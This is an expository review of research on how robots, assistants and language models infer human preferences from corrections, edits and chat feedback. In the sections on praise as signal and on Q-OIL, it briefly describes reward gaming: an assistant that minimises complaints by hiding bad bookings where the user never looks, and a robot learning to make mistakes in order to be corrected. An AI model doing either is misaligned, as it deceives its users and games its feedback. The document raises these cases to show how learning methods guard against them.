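Two people can ask for the same thing in different words. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who picks an expensive JetBlue flight. If she calls it "the JetBlue flight", the airline probably matters to her, and she may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal. The choice alone would suggest that she likes both JetBlue and high prices.

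Their model assumes that a speaker sometimes chooses words to get the right flight now and sometimes to describe what she likes in general:

P(u | r, C) = α · P_action(u | r, C) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | r)

Here r is her reward function and C is the set of flights on offer. The weight α measures how nearsighted she is, and at α = 1 she uses her words only to identify a flight.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers for a booking game. One player had a secret set of preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The other player tried to book it. Both earned more if the booker learned the preferences well enough to stop asking, so the first player had a reason to teach. The researchers collected 2,568 messages and measured how often each learner's estimate of the preferences would pick the best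 flight from new sets of three:

| What the learner uses | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words refer to | 52.8% |
| Only the words, as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both, with α at 0.5 | 59.1% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, and knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly would give 60.2 per cent. A learner that uses only the chosen flight ignores the user's wording, like a calendar assistant that records "10:00" and discards how the user put it. In this game, the wording was more useful than the choice, especially early on. As messages accumulated, people kept mentioning the same few features, but their choices kept providing new information about the others.

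The test used the 91 games in which the players communicated best, so it may overstate how much a typical person's wording reveals. The system uses BERT, a language model from 2018, so the comparison between the rows is more informative today than the scores themselves. Some wording would remain ambiguous even with a better language model. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may only be saying which flight she means. "The slot after lunch" could likewise express a preference for afternoons or just identify the 14:00 slot.

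### Praise and blame as messages

Even a bare "no" can be meant to teach. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people use praise and punishment as incentives or as signals. It gives the example of an owner who wants her dog Fido to follow a garden path to the house and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido learns the route if he takes the biscuits as a sign that he is going the right way, but if he simply wants biscuits, he learns to walk back and forth along the path and never goes in.

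Computer scientists call this loop a positive reward cycle, meaning a route that returns to its starting point with rewards and punishments that add up to more than zero. For example, if a step forward earns 1 point and a step back loses 0.5, each round trip earns half a point. A teacher needs to avoid such loops only when using the biscuits as incentives rather than signals. The teacher can do so by rewarding Fido only when he reaches the house or by punishing backward steps more heavily.

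Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. Some of the dogs treated feedback as an incentive, and others treated it as a signal. They found that people were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments as signals. The trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have punished a route they had reason to expect in order to tell the dog that it wasn't the route they wanted.

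A learner should therefore treat "no" as evidence about the right action, not as a penalty to minimise. An assistant that tried to minimise complaints might put bad bookings where the user never looks.

The recipient also has to understand the message correctly. Mott and Solomon (2025) asked laypeople about punishments directed either at a person or at an action. When the recipient mistook one kind for the other, participants expected the recipient's future behaviour to follow from the mistaken belief.

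### What the listener has to know

The Tuesday booking shows how much depends on whether the assistant knows that the user is teaching. Suppose a user who isn't teaching is equally likely to think of any of the three alternatives, and says it if it seems better than the booking. Removing a complaint is worth two points to her, β is 1, and the assistant logs every booking. After "Tuesday at 10:00", it should believe the following:

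| What the assistant assumes | Only the hour was wrong | Only the day was wrong | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is not teaching | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| There is an even chance that she is teaching | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| She is teaching | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If she is teaching, the assistant can tell from her reply whether she would also have liked a different day. If she isn't, the same words are an ordinary comparison and leave that uncertain. The certainty in the last row comes from assuming that she never names a slot she has a complaint about. Real conversation is less strict, but the foil would still reveal more than a comparison if she made occasional exceptions.

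The experiments give only limited support for assuming that users correct an AI to teach it, because Sumers and colleagues asked their guides to choose the most helpful message, and Lin and colleagues paid their players for getting preferences across. Someone who corrects her calendar assistant between two calls may only want that meeting moved. Even the guides mostly gave instructions when they had a single patch to think about. It therefore seems safer to assume that the user is thinking only about the current task unless she gives a reason, states a rule or says something like "from now on".

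A teacher also leaves out what she thinks the learner already knows. The mushroom study varied where the tourists were going but not what they knew, so it doesn't show how well people judge a learner's knowledge. Judging this may be especially hard with an AI system, because users often can't tell what it remembers.

For example, the user may have told the assistant last month that Tuesdays are a last resort. This week no other day is free, so the assistant books Tuesday at 8:00, and she replies "10:00, not 8:00". If the assistant still has last month's message, it should conclude that 8:00 is too early and that Tuesdays are still a last resort. But if a reset has erased the message, reasoning from the fact that she changed only the time would lead it to conclude that Tuesdays suit her.

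## What do people do when they correct a robot?

Most experiments on foils have asked people about someone else's question, story or advice. Roboticists have instead recorded thousands of corrections as people made them. When a supervisor moves a robot's arm by hand, the path the arm was going to follow is the fact, and the path she gives it is the foil. The recordings also show when she stepped in, and sometimes what would have happened if she hadn't.

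### The assumption that a push reveals the objective

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, such as carrying a coffee mug too high above a table.

Like the grounding function described earlier, their method bends the planned path in the direction of the push, and it treats the result as the path the person wants. The probability of a bent path follows the Boltzmann formula, with a charge for effort:

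P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Here ξ_R is the planned path and ξ_H the bent one. Φ adds up the features along a path, and θ holds their weights. The number λ sets how much the person minds the effort of moving the robot. After some approximations, the robot's estimate of the weights changes by a simple rule, in which α is the size of the step:

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

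If the bent path keeps the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up in proportion to the difference.

Ten people with technical backgrounds pushed a robot to correct it in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower, and keeping it clear of a laptop. They needed less force and time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it always returned to its old path, and the learning robot also came closer to the desired behaviour.

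However, the researchers had chosen that behaviour themselves. They showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little intervention as possible. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can learn from pushes when people know the ideal path and aim for it, but not what people aim for when nobody has told them. In later work, Losey and the same three colleagues accept that people often push imprecisely, and they try to reduce what the robot learns by accident.

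### When people step in

Some models of human supervision assume that people intervene when the robot's current action is bad enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with what people did. Eight people familiar with steering robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three pick-and-place or assembly tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse at any time. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 time steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

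To judge the actions, the researchers trained a separate reference policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each task and used it to estimate the value of every situation and action. The only reward came from completing the task, and it was smaller the longer the robot took. A situation therefore had a higher value if the robot could finish quickly from there. The value was roughly γ^d, where d is the number of steps still needed and γ is a number slightly below one.

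By this standard, the robot's current action was about as good when people intervened as when they left it alone. But people tended to take over when the robot had made no recent progress, meaning that the value had levelled off or fallen over the last k steps.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a model in which a person intervenes with one probability when progress falls below a threshold and with another probability otherwise. They chose k and the threshold to fit the human data, using the same settings for every person and task. They then tested the model on data they had held back:

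| Model of when people intervene | Predicted interventions that were real | Real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| When progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| When the current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| At random, as often as people do | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model did best, but more than four in five of its predicted interventions were false alarms. In a second test, four people supervised robots that used six learning methods. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress model produced the same ranking as the human supervisors, which would happen by chance once in 720 times if all rankings were equally likely. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for people when researchers compare learning methods, but less direct evidence about why people intervene.

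The instructions may also have influenced the result. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", but it is unclear whether the researchers had told them to. If they had, the finding partly measures how well people followed instructions.

Other evidence suggests that people, especially beginners, step in when a robot visibly stalls. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Each person could help once per system, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in earlier than the others and relied on clear signs, such as the robot having stopped. With their help, the robot did not explore statistically significantly more ground than it did alone. People with more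 experience gave it longer to free itself, and their interventions helped, though only five participants counted as experienced. In one tunnel system, the robot did better without help.

A robot can also be wrong without stalling. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm's planned path sometimes led to the wrong hole or missed the holes. Half the participants supervised a capable robot, whose plan would succeed in 75 per cent of attempts, and half supervised a weak one, whose plan would succeed in 25 per cent.

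People corrected the capable robot earlier than the weak one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the capable robot and wait longer. When the arm took the most direct path, people corrected the capable robot with 14 per cent of its path left, on average, and the weak one with 5 per cent left. They also interrupted 9.8 per cent of the capable robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0 per cent of the weak robot's.

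The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard. In the why-question experiment, prior expectation did not reliably predict which foil people had in mind, but here it seems to affect how soon they object. The delay in correcting the weak robot may also have a simpler explanation, which is that it needed correcting in three out of four attempts, so its supervisors could save themselves work by letting it carry each shape most of the way.

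The paper also reports that people failed to correct 11 per cent of the weak robot's failures but only 3 per cent of the capable robot's. These figures don't fit the paper's other numbers. The 30 people with the weak robot watched 1,440 attempts that were going to fail. If they had missed 11 per cent, they would have made fewer than 1,300 corrections, even counting unnecessary ones, but the paper lists 1,411.

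The numbers fit much better if the paper has swapped two measures. In that case, supervisors missed only 4 per cent of the weak robot's failures and 7 per cent of the capable robot's, while 11 per cent of the weak robot's uncorrected attempts and 3 per cent of the capable robot's were failures. The lack of a correction would then have been a less reliable sign of success with the weak robot, because it failed so often.

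In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used a larger dataset from the same kind of experiment to find out which features of the arm's motion predict a correction. They gave a neural network seven features, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. This network predicted corrections better than one given only the path's efficiency, the feature that Boltzmann models of corrections usually use.

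Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions for most of the movement. This need not conflict with the finding about progress, because an arm heading for the wrong hole on a board may still be getting closer to the right one. Distance would then be a poor warning sign, though it would be a good one for an arm that is stuck.

Predicting when a person will correct a robot is difficult even with good data. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a system that learned from the situations just before people intervened. In a marker-insertion task, it recognised 17 of 36 new corrections as they were about to begin.

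### How good the corrections are

A person can be right to intervene and still choose a poor alternative. To measure this, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared the number of steps the task would take after the person's action with the number after the best action:

suboptimality = steps needed after the chosen action / steps needed after the best action

A score of 1 is perfect by definition. Corrective actions averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for actions from demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task. A score of 3 can mean three steps instead of one or 300 instead of 100, so the average doesn't show how much time people lost. Corrections also did poorly on another measure. In 83 per cent of cases, the robot moved towards success more slowly under a person's control than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30 per cent it ended up further from success than when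 the person took over.

Corrections may be worse than demonstrations because the person takes over from a harder position, when the robot may already be stuck. In a demonstration, the person starts from a normal position and can plan ahead.

The researchers also compared the person's action with the one the robot would have taken. By this measure, the person's action was better in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant, so for some people nearly half of the corrections did not improve on the robot's action.

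That result is a problem for any learner that assumes a correction is always better than what it replaces. However, the measure scores single actions, and a good correction can begin with one that looks bad, such as backing away from an object to get a better grip. It also rewards only finishing soon, so a person who moves slowly to avoid knocking something over gets a poor score. The values come from a policy the researchers trained, and they may be wrong in situations the policy rarely encountered.

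People also used different strategies from the one the robot eventually learned. People and the final policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but they tended to choose different actions in the same situations. The paper gives the example of grasping an object from the left or the right. A supervisor who takes over and grasps it from the right has shown one way to succeed, but she may have nothing against the left. A robot could wrongly infer from her correction that she prefers the right, and a robot that copies every correction may end up switching between strategies.

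For this reason, the learning method in *Q-OIL* treats corrections as hints about what to try. The robot gets a bonus for the actions a person took while in control, in addition to the reward for completing the task. A simple bonus would also make the mistakes that led to the correction look valuable, so the robot might learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected. To prevent this, the method keeps a second estimate of value that excludes the bonus, and uses that estimate to value what happens after each step.

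Two-armed robots using the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of 30 trials and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent of 10 trials. Without the bonus, the success rates were 0 and 30 per cent. These tests are small, but they suggest that a learner can benefit from corrections without assuming they are optimal.

### What the moments before a correction add

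The two-item reading of a correction compares the new behaviour with the behaviour it replaced. Wang and Fitzgerald also use what the robot did before the person stepped in. They analyse 876 corrections from the shape-sorting experiments. The full dataset contains 3,585 corrections by 120 people, but about three-quarters came in the last tenth of the robot's path. They left these out so that there would be enough movement before and after each intervention to compare.

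They turned each remaining correction into preference pairs, each stating that one piece of behaviour is better than another. They tried several ways of building the pairs:

| Part of the recording | Assumption | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention | The correction beats the rest of the robot's plan | The two paths as wholes |
| After the intervention | The correction beats the plan throughout | The two paths at 30 matching points |
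| Before the intervention | The robot's behaviour gets steadily worse | Each moment beats the next |
| Before the intervention | It improves up to a peak, then gets worse | Each moment beats the one before it until the peak, and the one after it from then on |

A neural network learned a value function from these pairs. The function scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one item is preferred to another depends on the difference between their values, but the errors are normally distributed instead of Gumbel-distributed.

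Nobody can look up a person's real values, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the value functions on two practical tasks. For goal inference, the system worked out how well each point on a grid explained the correction as a movement towards that point. The researchers then measured how far its probabilities were from a target distribution centred on the correct hole (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match). For forecasting, the system predicted how many seconds remained before the person would step in. In the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings, the average errors were as follows:

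| Preference pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| After, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After, matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before, steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before, peak then worse | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

People's actions after stepping in showed where they wanted the shape to go better than the robot's earlier behaviour did, but the robot's earlier behaviour was more useful for predicting when they would step in. In the final comparison, a system that combined the matching points with the steady decline had the lowest error for goals, and the steady decline alone had the lowest error for forecasts. The combined system was never significantly worse than the best system, and it worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

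These results show that the comparisons help a machine interpret corrections, but Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that people preferred each corrected path and did not test it. Training also used the correct answers, because it adjusted the value function until the correct hole came out as the most likely goal. The experimenters had asked people to match colours, and this determined which hole was correct, so the system recovered an instruction rather than a personal preference.

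Wang and colleagues studied how much the timing of an intervention adds to what the movement itself shows about a person's goal. Suppose a robot arm carrying a shape is equally close to a red hole and a blue one, then turns towards the red. Someone who wants the shape in the blue hole is likely to step in soon after the turn, while someone who wants it in the red hole has no reason to. By Bayesian updating, an intervention at that point raises the odds that the goal is the blue hole, even before the person moves the arm.

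The timing of a correction helped the system predict the person's goal when its only other data were where she had grasped the arm and which way she had started to move it. This held for corrections in the first 90 per cent of the robot's path, but when the researchers included later ones, timing made the predictions worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

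A typed "10:00, not 8:00" resembles the point where a person lets go of the robot, because the alternative is complete by the time the assistant receives it. The robot data therefore give little reason to expect the assistant to learn much about the hour a user wants from how quickly she replied.

### When one push is only a step

A person correcting a robot sometimes leaves it in a position she doesn't want it to keep. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wet side of a table. The user wants the bag on the dry side, without the arms squeezing or stretching it. She can push only one arm at a time, so her first push moves the bag the right way but deforms it. Her second push moves the other arm and restores the shape.

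A robot that interprets each push separately will take the first as a sign that she doesn't care about the bag's shape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each push earns one point for bringing the bag closer to the dry side. The first push also distorts the bag, which loses two points if she cares about its shape and none if she doesn't. The second push restores any points lost this way. The robot starts with even odds that she cares, and β is 1.

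Compared with doing nothing, the first push is worth −1 to someone who cares and the second is worth 3, while each is worth 1 to someone who doesn't. If the robot judges each push this way, it lowers its probability that the person cares from 50 to 32 per cent after both pushes. If it instead compares making both pushes with stopping after one or not pushing at all, it raises that probability from 50 to 56 per cent. The increase is correct, because someone who cares has more reason to finish what she started.

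Li and colleagues' more elaborate method adds up the rewards of the paths that successive pushes produce, giving less weight to earlier paths, and subtracts a penalty for effort. It then compares the result with the highest total the person could have achieved under each candidate reward function. This also lets the robot learn during the task instead of waiting for the final path.

Nine people corrected two real arms carrying a bag, and the robot had to identify their reward function from three candidates:

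| How the robot read the pushes | Correct reward function identified |
|---|---|
| As a sequence | 82% |
| One at a time | 31% |
| From the final path only | 53% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, so reading the pushes one at a time was no better than chance. Reading the final path worked better, but that path still contained stretches where the bag was out of shape. In a simpler online task with a single robot, where people could correct almost everything, the final path was about as informative as the sequence. As in the 2017 study, the researchers assigned the reward function and showed participants the desired path, so the result concerns how people carry out a known goal when they can't reach it in one move.

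The same difficulty can arise with a calendar assistant. If a user says "Thursday, not Tuesday" to make room on Tuesday for another meeting, moving the first meeting is a step in her plan, and the assistant would be wrong to conclude that she likes Thursdays. Her next request may make the reason clear.

### Effort, motor limits and habit

A person who moves a robot also has to consider what her own body can do. In Bajcsy and colleagues' formula, suppose the only thing that matters is how far she lowers the mug. If she lowers it by a distance d, the gain is θd and the effort costs λd². The most likely push is the one that makes the difference largest:

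d = θ / 2λ

Someone who cares twice as much pushes twice as far, but so does someone who cares the same amount and finds the arm half as hard to move. The robot can't distinguish the two from a single push. Its learning rule doesn't account for how hard the arm is to move, because the effort penalty does not depend on θ and drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore learns less from the first push of a person who finds the arm heavy, and she may have to push again.

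A robot also should not infer much about a person's precision from how hard they push. Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiment compared the physical effort of each correction with how close it brought the shape to the correct position and angle. The correlation was positive in all six groups, and the paper treats this as support for the usual assumption that people trade effort against precision. But the correlations ranged from only 0.01 to 0.18.

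People's corrections also vary less than the robot's joints would allow. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, people corrected an arm with seven joints, and two or three directions of movement, depending on the task, accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of their corrections. The task may need only those movements, or people may find them natural. Either way, this is a problem for Jeon and colleagues' stronger reading of a correction, which treats every push the person didn't make as one she considered and rejected.

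In the tunnel experiment, most of Jiang and colleagues' participants, whatever their experience, marked a point close to where the robot already was. This resembles the closest-alternative rule for foils, although a stuck robot may simply need a nearby point to get moving again.

The recordings therefore support the two-item reading better than the stronger one. Corrections usually improved on what the robot was doing, as when people left the shapes close to the right holes, but a better path was often available. Even the two-item reading doesn't always hold, since people interrupted some attempts that would have succeeded and made some robots slower.

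People's corrections fall short partly for physical reasons, which don't apply to corrections made in words. "10:00" and "14:00" take the same effort to type, so effort can't explain why a user picks one over the other, and she doesn't have to pass through 9:00 to reach 10:00. Effort may still explain why she names a single slot instead of writing out a rule. Habit can affect both kinds of correction, but differently. A practised movement is easy to make, whereas an hour comes to mind because it is common, has worked well before or suits the conversation. A learner with a good model of how people push robots would therefore still need a separate model of what they say.

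## What alternatives do people supply when they correct a chatbot or its writing?

Developers train language models on three kinds of human feedback, which differ in who supplies the alternative. In standard preference training, a model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. When a person edits a draft, she writes the alternative herself. In a chat, she may tell the model what she wanted instead, or only that its answer was wrong. Developers often train on all three with the same formula, which doesn't account for where the alternative came from.

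### Two answers from the machine

Suppose the user asks her assistant for an email that moves a meeting to 10:00. In preference training, she would see two drafts and pick one. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, comes from the Bradley-Terry model:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the request, y_w is the draft she preferred, y_l is the other draft, and r is the reward function the system is learning. The loss is 0.13 if r scores her preferred draft two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if r scores it two points lower. Training adjusts r to reduce the average loss over many pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself. It sets the reward of an answer to β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more likely the model has become to write that answer since training began.

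The loss assumes that the person compared only these two answers, which is true in preference training. The system's choice of pair also didn't depend on which answer she would prefer, so it cancels out, as salience did for spoken corrections in a complete log. However, she can only choose between answers the system has written. If she wants two lines and both answers run to three paragraphs, her choice won't show it.

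D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out two more gaps in what a pair of answers shows. A pair shows that one answer is better than the other, but not that it is good. If the winners typically deserve 8 out of 10 and the losers 6, a model that already writes at a 9 may get worse by becoming more like the winners. The two answers may also differ in many ways unrelated to the person's choice.

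### An edit as model answer, comparison or cost

If the user edits the email instead, the draft is the fact and her version is the foil. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from such an edit. The system can imitate her version, which works best if she fixed everything she disliked. It can treat her version as preferred to the draft, which assumes only that she improved it. Or it can measure how much she changed and try to write drafts that need less editing.

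The size of an edit measures the user's effort, which may not match how much she cared about the change. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" replaces only one word but may prevent a missed meeting. A user who turns paragraphs into bullet points changes every line, though she may only mildly prefer the new format.

Treating the edit as a pair is the two-item reading of a correction. But the person wrote one of the two answers, so the reason she thought of it may no longer cancel out. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model still applies if her edits satisfy what they call the balance equation:

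q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that she turns draft y into y′, and π* is the ideal model for her. If the ideal model would write y′ three times as often as y, she must be three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y.

The salience rule shows when this is plausible. Suppose one alternative comes to the user's mind, and she makes the change with the Bradley-Terry probability that it is better. The equation then holds if she is as likely to think of y′ when she reads y as to think of y when she reads y′. Closeness could meet this condition, because two drafts differ by the same number of words in either direction, but custom does not. Suppose she likes "Cheers" and "Best regards" equally. When a draft ends with "Cheers", she thinks of the more conventional "Best regards" 90 per cent of the time, but when it ends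 with "Best regards", she thinks of "Cheers" only 10 per cent of the time. If the assistant uses both endings equally often, nine in ten of her edits between them will produce "Best regards". A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry loss will then estimate that she values "Best regards" 2.2 points more.

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and DPO on edits by simulated users, played by a language model. "Strong" users fixed everything that went against their hidden preferences, while "weak" users fixed only some of it. The trained systems then wrote for a strong user. The table gives the editing their texts still needed, relative to the length of the text, so lower is better:

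| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edit | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitating a weak user's edits barely helped, because a text with only half its flaws fixed is a poor model to copy. DPO worked better with partial edits, but when the edits came from a strong user, it produced worse summaries than no training at all. Combining the two losses worked best for summaries but not for emails. A developer therefore needs to know how thoroughly people edit before choosing a method.

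### What edits reveal about preferences

A system can also infer a preference from an edit and put it into words. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. After each substantial edit, their system guessed which preference would explain it and reused these guesses for similar documents. Over 200 rounds, the best versions reduced the amount of editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails.

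But a system can need fewer edits without correctly identifying what the user wants. The version that did best on emails wrote descriptions that matched the right type of document only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Another version matched 49 per cent but needed about 50 per cent more edits. The simulation also based its edits on a hidden preference, so it shows only that software can sometimes recover such a preference when one exists. People's edits may not have such a simple cause.

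For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. The writers agreed on seven kinds of flaw, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. Experts largely preferred text that other experts had edited, which supports treating such edits as improvements. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used the edits to train reward models for writing quality, and professionals' judgements agreed with the models' scores.

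These edits show which flaws professionals found worth fixing in a given paragraph, but they provide little evidence about whether the writers would have preferred a different paragraph altogether. A paid editor is also likely to be more thorough than a user who wants to send an email quickly.

Sometimes one person objects to an answer and another edits it. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset with more than 7,000 annotators, some people wrote feedback on a model's answers and separate groups edited the answers to follow it. The alternative in such a pair reflects the editor's interpretation of the feedback.

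### Whether small edits are better evidence

Edits stay close to the draft, which may be an advantage. If two texts differ in only one respect, a preference between them must concern that respect, whereas a preference between two separately written texts could have many reasons. This resembles Lipton's point that a foil holds fixed whatever it shares with the fact.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the idea with an AI reviser. They took answers by a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had GPT-4 Turbo improve each one while changing as little as possible. They compared these pairs with three other kinds, all based on the same 32,000 prompts, and trained the small model on each kind with five different methods. The table shows the largest gain on a benchmark of hard questions, in percentage points:

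| How the pair came about | Best of five methods | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| A judge picks between two of the model's answers | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| A judge picks between answers by other models | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a new answer, which counts as the winner | 2.45 | −5.00 |

The first and last rows are the most useful comparison, because the same stronger model wrote the winning answers in both. Its revisions helped more than its new answers, so it probably matters how close the winner is to the loser. But the revisions worked best with a loss that explicitly makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. DPO only widens the gap between them, and can make both less likely. With DPO, the revisions still did much better than the new answers, but they helped less than either kind of pair picked by a judge. On a second benchmark,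 pairs of the model's own answers did better than revisions.

Even a small revision can change several things. In an example from the paper, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Comparing the two versions doesn't show which change made the answer better. Since an AI wrote the revisions, the experiment is about training models, not about which flaws people choose to fix.

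An example with invented numbers shows why a learner can infer more from a person's edit than from her choice between two drafts. Suppose the user cares about only one of four things in an email (its tone, length, greeting or order), and getting it right is worth two points to her. The learner starts by treating all four as equally likely, and β is 1. If she picks between two drafts that differ in all four, and the one she picks is better on each, the learner still gives each a probability of 25 per cent. If she edits only the tone, a Bradley-Terry comparison of the edited and original drafts raises the probability that she cares about tone to 37 per cent. If the learner also assumes that she considered all four changes and chose one by the Boltzmann formula, the probability rises to 71 per cent.

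Much of the evidence therefore lies in her choice to change the tone rather than something else, and a pairwise loss doesn't take that choice into account. To use the choice safely, we need to know why she made it. If she changed the tone only because she noticed a stiff phrase, and would have cared more about the length had she thought of it, the 71 per cent figure is too high.

A small edit is good evidence of what a person wants when she changes a feature because she objects to that feature, and when the version she wants is close to the draft. But it is weak evidence about anything she left alone. For example, her edits to an email won't show that she would rather have phoned her colleagues.

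### What people leave uncorrected

*OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) examined when people choose to correct an AI. Eight people aged 20 to 25 animated sketches with an AI that first proposed which pen strokes belonged to which object, then proposed a path for each object. At both steps, participants could accept the proposal, repair it by hand or have the AI try again.

Participants accepted 27 of the 32 proposals immediately. In interviews, they said they tolerated small deviations when further correction offered little benefit. Some expected the final rendering to smooth out the flaws, and others kept a motion they hadn't planned because they liked it. Paths they accepted at once took a median of 37 seconds to settle, compared with 93 seconds for those they corrected.

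If a user settles for an email that is good enough, sending it unedited shows only that no change she thought of seemed worth the trouble. Gao and colleagues' system keeps its current guess about the user's preference when she makes few or no edits, so it could go on repeating a mistake she tolerates.

Participants also chose their form of correction to suit the problem. They fixed local errors by hand, partly because a new attempt might spoil the parts they liked. They asked the AI to try again when the whole motion was wrong, such as when an object moved in the wrong direction, because the change was easier to describe than to redraw. If people correct writing the same way, a file of edits will mostly contain fixes to local flaws, and complaints about the whole approach will be in the chat log.

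The study had only five corrections, so the evidence for the pattern comes largely from participants' interviews. The researchers had also assigned the motions, so "good enough" partly meant close enough to the instructions.

### Objections in a chat

People who object in a chat often name no alternative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations with chatbots by hand and found 101 instances of feedback:

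| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and said how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without saying how to fix it | 13 |
| Praised the answer | 9 |

Only the third row clearly matches "10:00, not 8:00". A user who rephrases her request may reveal what she wanted by the words she changes, but the learner has to infer it.

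Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Three groups analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT: Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. For Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, 1,058 people held new conversations with 20 models, including GPT-5.4. Leaving out the first message of each conversation, the shares are:

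| Study | What counted | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Explicit approval or disapproval | 18% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2025 | A new attempt with added detail or feedback | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any feedback (second messages in 34 conversations) | 88% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | A new attempt or revision | 4% |

The first three rows describe the same collection, so much of the spread must come from definitions and samples. For example, "Now make it shorter" can count as a complaint about length or as the next step in the task. The figure in the last row may also be low partly because the models were better.

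Users also leave much of their dissatisfaction out of their messages. Participants in *ThoughtTrace* privately noted their reactions to the chatbot's answers. One, who was preparing for a conference abroad, thought the travel checklist they received was generic and ignored the conference. They then asked for a structured breakdown without mentioning this complaint. A learner given only that message might infer that the traveller cared about layout.

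Developers who train a model on pairs of answers need an alternative even when the user has supplied none. In their 2025 paper, Jin and colleagues had a language model rewrite its answer in response to the user's objection, discarded rewrites that scored lower than the original, and used DPO to favour the rest. The preferred answer was the model's guess at what would have satisfied the user. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's original answers with new ones by Llama, so the user had seen neither answer in the pair, although the DPO loss treats her as having preferred one to the other.

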